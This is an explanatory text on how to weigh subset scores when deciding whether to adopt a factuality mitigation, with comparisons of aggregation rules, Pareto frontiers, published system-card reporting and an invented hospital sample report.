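Suppose the hospital now has a reliable score for every subset, and some scores went up while others went down. To decide whether to switch the mitigation on, it needs a rule for combining the scores, and two sensible rules can lead to opposite decisions from the same results.

### Five rules, one set of results

- The use-weighted average multiplies each subset's accuracy by its expected share of real questions, then adds up the results.
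- The unweighted mean adds up the subsets' accuracies and divides by the number of subsets.
- The worst-subset score is the lowest accuracy of any subset.
- The largest loss is the biggest fall in any subset's accuracy, compared with the baseline.
- A limit on broken answers caps the share of right answers in each subset that may become wrong.

In the 1,000-question example, accuracy went from 90% to 91% on agreement questions, from 40% to 75% on correction questions and from 60% to 15% on resistance questions. The rules give these results:

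| Rule | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use-weighted average, if use matches the benchmark | 77.0% | 80.2% | +3.2 |
| Use-weighted average, with the poorly maintained store | 68.0% | 57.4% | −10.6 |
| Unweighted mean | 63.3% | 60.3% | −3.0 |
| Worst subset | 40% | 15% | −25 |
| Largest loss | | | −45 |
| Highest rate of broken answers in a subset | | at least 75% | |

The use-weighted average is suitable when you know what users will ask and all errors are about equally harmful. Its accuracy depends on the expected shares, so a report should state where they came from, such as a log of past questions.

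The unweighted mean suits the maker of a general benchmark, who can't know each user's mix of questions. But the mean depends on how the maker divides the questions into subsets. If the maker split the correction questions into two subsets, say medicine and history, each with the same accuracies as before, the unweighted mean would rise by 6.5 points instead of falling by 3, even though all the answers would be the same.

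The worst-subset score is useful for setting a minimum standard, such as when a system must work acceptably for every group of patients. But it is a poor guide to whether a mitigation did damage. If accuracy on resistance questions had fallen from 60% to 41%, the worst-subset score would still have risen from 40% to 41%, because the correction subset had the lowest accuracy before the mitigation.

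Someone replacing a system that people already rely on should look at the largest loss, which would catch that 19-point fall. A limit on broken answers is stricter, since it also counts losses that are offset by gains in the same subset. For example, the agreement subset gained a point but lost 4.8% of its right answers. *MUSCLE* (2024), a study of language-model updates, found more broken answers when the overall gain was small, so a limit may matter most for changes that look minor. A limit of zero would block almost every change, because even a second run of the baseline breaks some answers.

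The hospital can combine these rules, for example by choosing the method with the best use-weighted average among those that stay within the limits. It can also use the mitigation for only some questions. In the example, using the baseline for resistance questions and the mitigation for all others would get 84.7% right, but the system would have to recognize resistance questions. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* tried a simple switch that sent risky questions back to the older model. The best warning signal differed between tasks and between updates, so the switch would also need testing on each subset.

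### Weighting by harm

An average that weights every question equally counts a wrong visiting hour as much as a wrong dose. This is a value judgment, as any other weighting would be. *Beyond Arrow* (2026), which applies voting theory to benchmarks, repeats an earlier description of ranking by the mean as resting on "unspoken utilitarian principles".

In the example, the method gains 77 right answers on agreement and correction questions and loses 45 on resistance questions. It therefore does more harm than good if an error on a resistance question is more than 77 / 45 = 1.7 times as bad as an error elsewhere. Publishing this ratio is often better than picking an exact weight, because readers only need to decide whether they consider resistance errors more or less than 1.7 times as bad as other errors.

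Harm weights are justified when the harms clearly differ and someone who knows the field, such as a pharmacist, can estimate them before seeing the results. A tester who sets the weights afterwards can choose ones that produce the conclusion they want. The report should always include the unweighted scores as well.

### Pareto frontiers

When two goals conflict and people disagree about how much of one to give up for the other, a Pareto frontier helps narrow the choice. A system is on the frontier if no other system is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one.

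The image questions in *The FACTS Leaderboard* provide a real example. For each response, a judge decides whether it covers the essential facts and whether it avoids contradicting the image, the reference facts or common knowledge. These are six of the 15 models:

| Model | Covers the essential facts | No contradiction | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.4% | 57.3% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7% | 58.8% | Yes |
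| o3 | 62.2% | 55.7% | No |
| GPT-5 | 59.9% | 64.7% | Yes |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.8% | 65.1% | Yes |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.3% | 65.0% | No |

The other nine are off the frontier. Both Gemini models in the table beat o3 on both goals, so anyone who cares only about these two goals has no reason to choose o3. A frontier drawn without intervals can also exclude a model that is effectively tied with another. GPT-5.1 is off the frontier only because GPT-5 mini is ahead by 0.5 and 0.1 points, which is far too little to mean anything.

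Many mitigations have a parameter that controls their strength, such as α in context-aware decoding or the threshold in selective answering. Each setting of the parameter gives one point on such a chart. A developer can discard the settings off the frontier without making a value judgment, but choosing among the rest requires one.

A change that improves at least one goal and worsens none is a Pareto improvement. In the 1,000-question example, neither adopting the method nor going back to the baseline is a Pareto improvement. With 20 subsets, nearly every method will be best at something and the Pareto frontier will exclude almost nothing, so the frontier works best with two or three goals.

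### What developers publish now

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced the FACTS suite partly to learn which kinds of use models struggle with. Its headline score is the unweighted mean of four subsets, and the main table also gives each subset's accuracy with a 95% interval. The table makes a fall easy to see:

| Subset | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search (questions that need web search) | 63.9% | 83.8% | +19.9 |
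| Parametric (facts from memory) | 63.2% | 76.4% | +13.2 |
| Multimodal (questions about images) | 46.9% | 46.1% | −0.8 |
| Grounding (long answers based on a document) | 74.2% | 69.0% | −5.2 |
| Unweighted mean | 62.1% | 68.8% | +6.7 |

The fall in Grounding is too large to be chance alone. The interval around it would be only about ±3 points even if the two runs had used different questions. A company that summarizes documents might therefore prefer the older model, although the newer one leads the ranking. The worst-subset score would not show this fall, because Multimodal is the lowest subset for both models. Each of the four subset scores is also an average. Search combines four types of question, one of which makes up almost half of the total, and the Search results table gives only totals.

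HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations, is known for a different kind of worst-case score, called worst-of-k. *Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios* (2026) describes the calculation for a dental test, which collects ten answers to each case, draws k of them at random, keeps the lowest score, and averages these over all cases. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), worst-case scores on HealthBench were a third lower. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) reports drops of between a third and two thirds at k = 10 on 60 cases of its own.

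Worst-of-k measures how much answers to the same question vary. A model with a 90% chance of being right on a question has a 35% chance of being right ten times in a row. But a model that repeats an outdated leaflet every time has the same score at k = 10 as at k = 1, so worst-of-k can't replace a worst-subset score.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four HealthBench scores but no worst-of-k score. GPT-6 Astra scored 36.6 on HealthBench Hard, a fixed set of difficult conversations, and 58.3 on the full set. OpenAI adjusts these scores for length, because longer responses have more chances to earn points, and also reports the unadjusted scores. The adjustment can change which model scores higher. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the adjusted HealthBench score rose from 56.5 to 57.0, while the unadjusted score fell from 58.4 to 55.6.

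For factual errors in general, the card uses one set of conversations in which users had reported a mistake. It reports how often a response contains any error and how often a response repeats the reported one, with no breakdown by topic. Neither metric measures how much correct content a response contains. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* had included such a measure for GPT-5.

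Elsewhere in the same card, OpenAI does break down a mitigation's effect by type of harm. A confirmation policy, which tells the model when to ask the user before acting, lowered Astra's overall rate of harmful outcomes in simulated office work from 3.4% to 3.0%. Unauthorized transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, but data leaks rose from 4.3% to 4.5% and service disruptions from 0.0% to 0.3%. The two increases are small enough to be noise. A report on a factuality mitigation could include the same kind of table.

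Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports the net score on the public questions of AA-Omniscience, split into correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions. Mythos 5.1 had about the same net score as Mythos 5, but the split shows that it abstained less and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The card gives no results by topic. The roughly 600 public questions would leave only about 15 for each of the 41 topics, but Anthropic could have reported results for the six broader domains. Another Anthropic system card has separate tests for false premises and for questions in several languages.

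Medical benchmarks tend to give more detail. *LiveMedBench* (2026) reports scores for 38 clinical specialties, and OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* compares models on particular failures, such as missing a warning sign. It is less common to count correct answers that become wrong. *StabilityBench* (2026) reports the share of questions that a model first answered correctly and then got wrong, although a change to the prompt caused those errors.

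### Objections

Reporting many numbers makes it easy to quote only the flattering ones. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, notes that the model ranked first on the AA-Omniscience index and 15th for avoiding false answers, so an admirer and a critic could each quote a true figure. The usual remedy is to choose the subsets and the decision rule in advance, as Magesh and colleagues did with their legal questions, and then publish every result.

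A tester can also check whether the verdict changes under a different rule. *FinTrace* (2026), a test of models on financial tasks, dropped each of its nine measures in turn, reweighted the measures, and replaced the mean with the median. The ranking of models hardly changed. But a stable ranking doesn't rule out a loss on one subset that the overall score hides, and in the 1,000-question example the verdict does change with the rule. Fixing subsets in advance can't stop a developer from choosing subsets unlikely to reveal a loss, so someone else should help choose them.

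Developers may also train on whatever subsets a benchmark publishes. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train on to reach first place. It assumes that training on a task puts the model first on that task and leaves its other scores unchanged. On a suite of 24 tasks, the median model had to train on 13 when models were ranked by their ordinary mean score, and on 22 when they were ranked by mean win rate, which counts how many rivals a model beats on each task. The paper doesn't examine worst-subset scores, but these look easy to manipulate. In the 1,000-question example, training on resistance questions alone could raise the worst-subset score from 15% to 75%.

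Keeping some questions secret helps. The FACTS suite publishes only part of its questions, and Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, runs all the tests. Developers can still write similar questions to train on. This isn't always bad, since a model that really learns to reject outdated leaflets is better. It is harmful when the model improves only on the benchmark's own style of question, and detecting that requires fresh questions from another source.

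The worst-subset score also tends to be too low because of sampling noise. If a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of 20 subsets of 50 questions, the lowest of the 20 scores will be about 69% on average. Scoring rules that give low scores extra weight, such as the harmonic mean, have a milder version of this problem. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examined a test of code speed that uses the harmonic mean and found that the worst ten of its 498 tasks accounted for between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in a system's score.

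Larger subsets and intervals deal with noise, but not with wrong labels. *DiagFlowBench* (2026), a test of diagnostic conversations, used the judge's disagreements with human graders to calculate how far they could shift each model's reported rate in the worst case. The shift was under 4 points for eight of the ten models and 8.7 points for the most affected one, and the ranking stayed the same. This check is good practice, and a 45-point loss would still be large after a shift of that size. But the check assumes that the human graders were right, so an expert should still read the errors in any subset that decides the outcome.

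Finer evaluation takes more work, but often less than people expect. Suppose 6% of a hospital's questions concern drugs with outdated leaflets. A test of 1,000 questions drawn in proportion to use would include only 60 of these. The hospital could instead include 200 and take fewer questions from the largest subset, keeping the total at 1,000. With the figures in the sample report below, this narrows the interval for outdated leaflets from ±13 points to ±7, and widens the interval for the use-weighted average only from ±2.7 to ±2.9.

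Labels are the larger expense. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) estimated accuracy for groups of people from 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled examples, with smaller errors than the rival methods it tested. It studied classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, so its results may not carry over to written answers. A small team may have to label only the two or three subsets where it expects harm, based on how the mitigation works, and accept that it will miss harm in others.

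### A sample report

All the figures here are invented. The first part records what the hospital decided before the test, along with a check for noise:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Mitigation | Retrieval from the hospital's store of drug leaflets |
| Baseline | Same model, prompt and settings, without retrieval |
| Questions | 1,000 unpublished questions about doses, written by pharmacists |
| Expected shares | From three months of logged questions |
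| Grading | By two pharmacists who don't know which run an answer came from; an answer is right if the dose is right |
| Limits for every subset | At most 10% of right answers may become wrong, and at most 25% may become abstentions |
| Noise check | A second baseline run turned 2% of right answers wrong |

In the results, "fixed" includes abstentions that became right answers, and "withheld" means right answers that became abstentions. The ± figures are 95% intervals.

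| Subset | Share in use | Questions | Right before | Right after | Change (points) | Fixed | Broken | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common drug, current leaflet | 60% | 400 | 320 (80%) | 360 (90%) | +10 ± 4 | 52 | 9 | 3 |
| Rare drug, current leaflet | 22% | 200 | 90 (45%) | 150 (75%) | +30 ± 7 | 68 | 6 | 2 |
| Outdated leaflet | 6% | 200 | 150 (75%) | 98 (49%) | −26 ± 7 | 6 | 57 | 1 |
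| No leaflet | 12% | 200 | 120 (60%) | 104 (52%) | −8 ± 6 | 10 | 4 | 22 |

Informativeness is the average number of details an answer gives out of four: dose, frequency, maximum and route.

| Subset | Wrong, before / after | Coverage, before / after | Details per answer, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common drug, current leaflet | 15% / 7% | 95% / 97% | 3.1 / 3.4 |
| Rare drug, current leaflet | 35% / 17% | 80% / 92% | 2.6 / 3.3 |
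| Outdated leaflet | 20% / 49% | 95% / 98% | 3.1 / 3.4 |
| No leaflet | 25% / 13% | 85% / 65% | 2.9 / 2.4 |

Use-weighted accuracy rises from 69.6% to 79.7%, a gain of 10.1 ± 2.9 points. The unweighted mean rises from 65.0% to 66.5%, and even the worst-subset score from 45% to 49%. Use-weighted accuracy would stay above the baseline until outdated leaflets made up about 32% of questions.

Retrieval nevertheless fails the test, because it turned 57 of the 150 right answers about drugs with outdated leaflets (38%) into wrong ones. Over 10,000 questions, the hospital could expect about 850 fewer wrong answers overall but 174 more about these drugs. The answers would also look more complete, so a nurse would have little reason to doubt them.

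On questions for which the store has no leaflet, the model lost 26 right answers, but 22 of them became abstentions, and the share of wrong answers fell by about half. These losses are within the limits, and a nurse can ask a pharmacist when the model declines to answer.

The hospital decides not to switch retrieval on yet. It will first replace the outdated leaflets, or remove them where no new version exists, and then repeat both runs with new questions about the same drugs.
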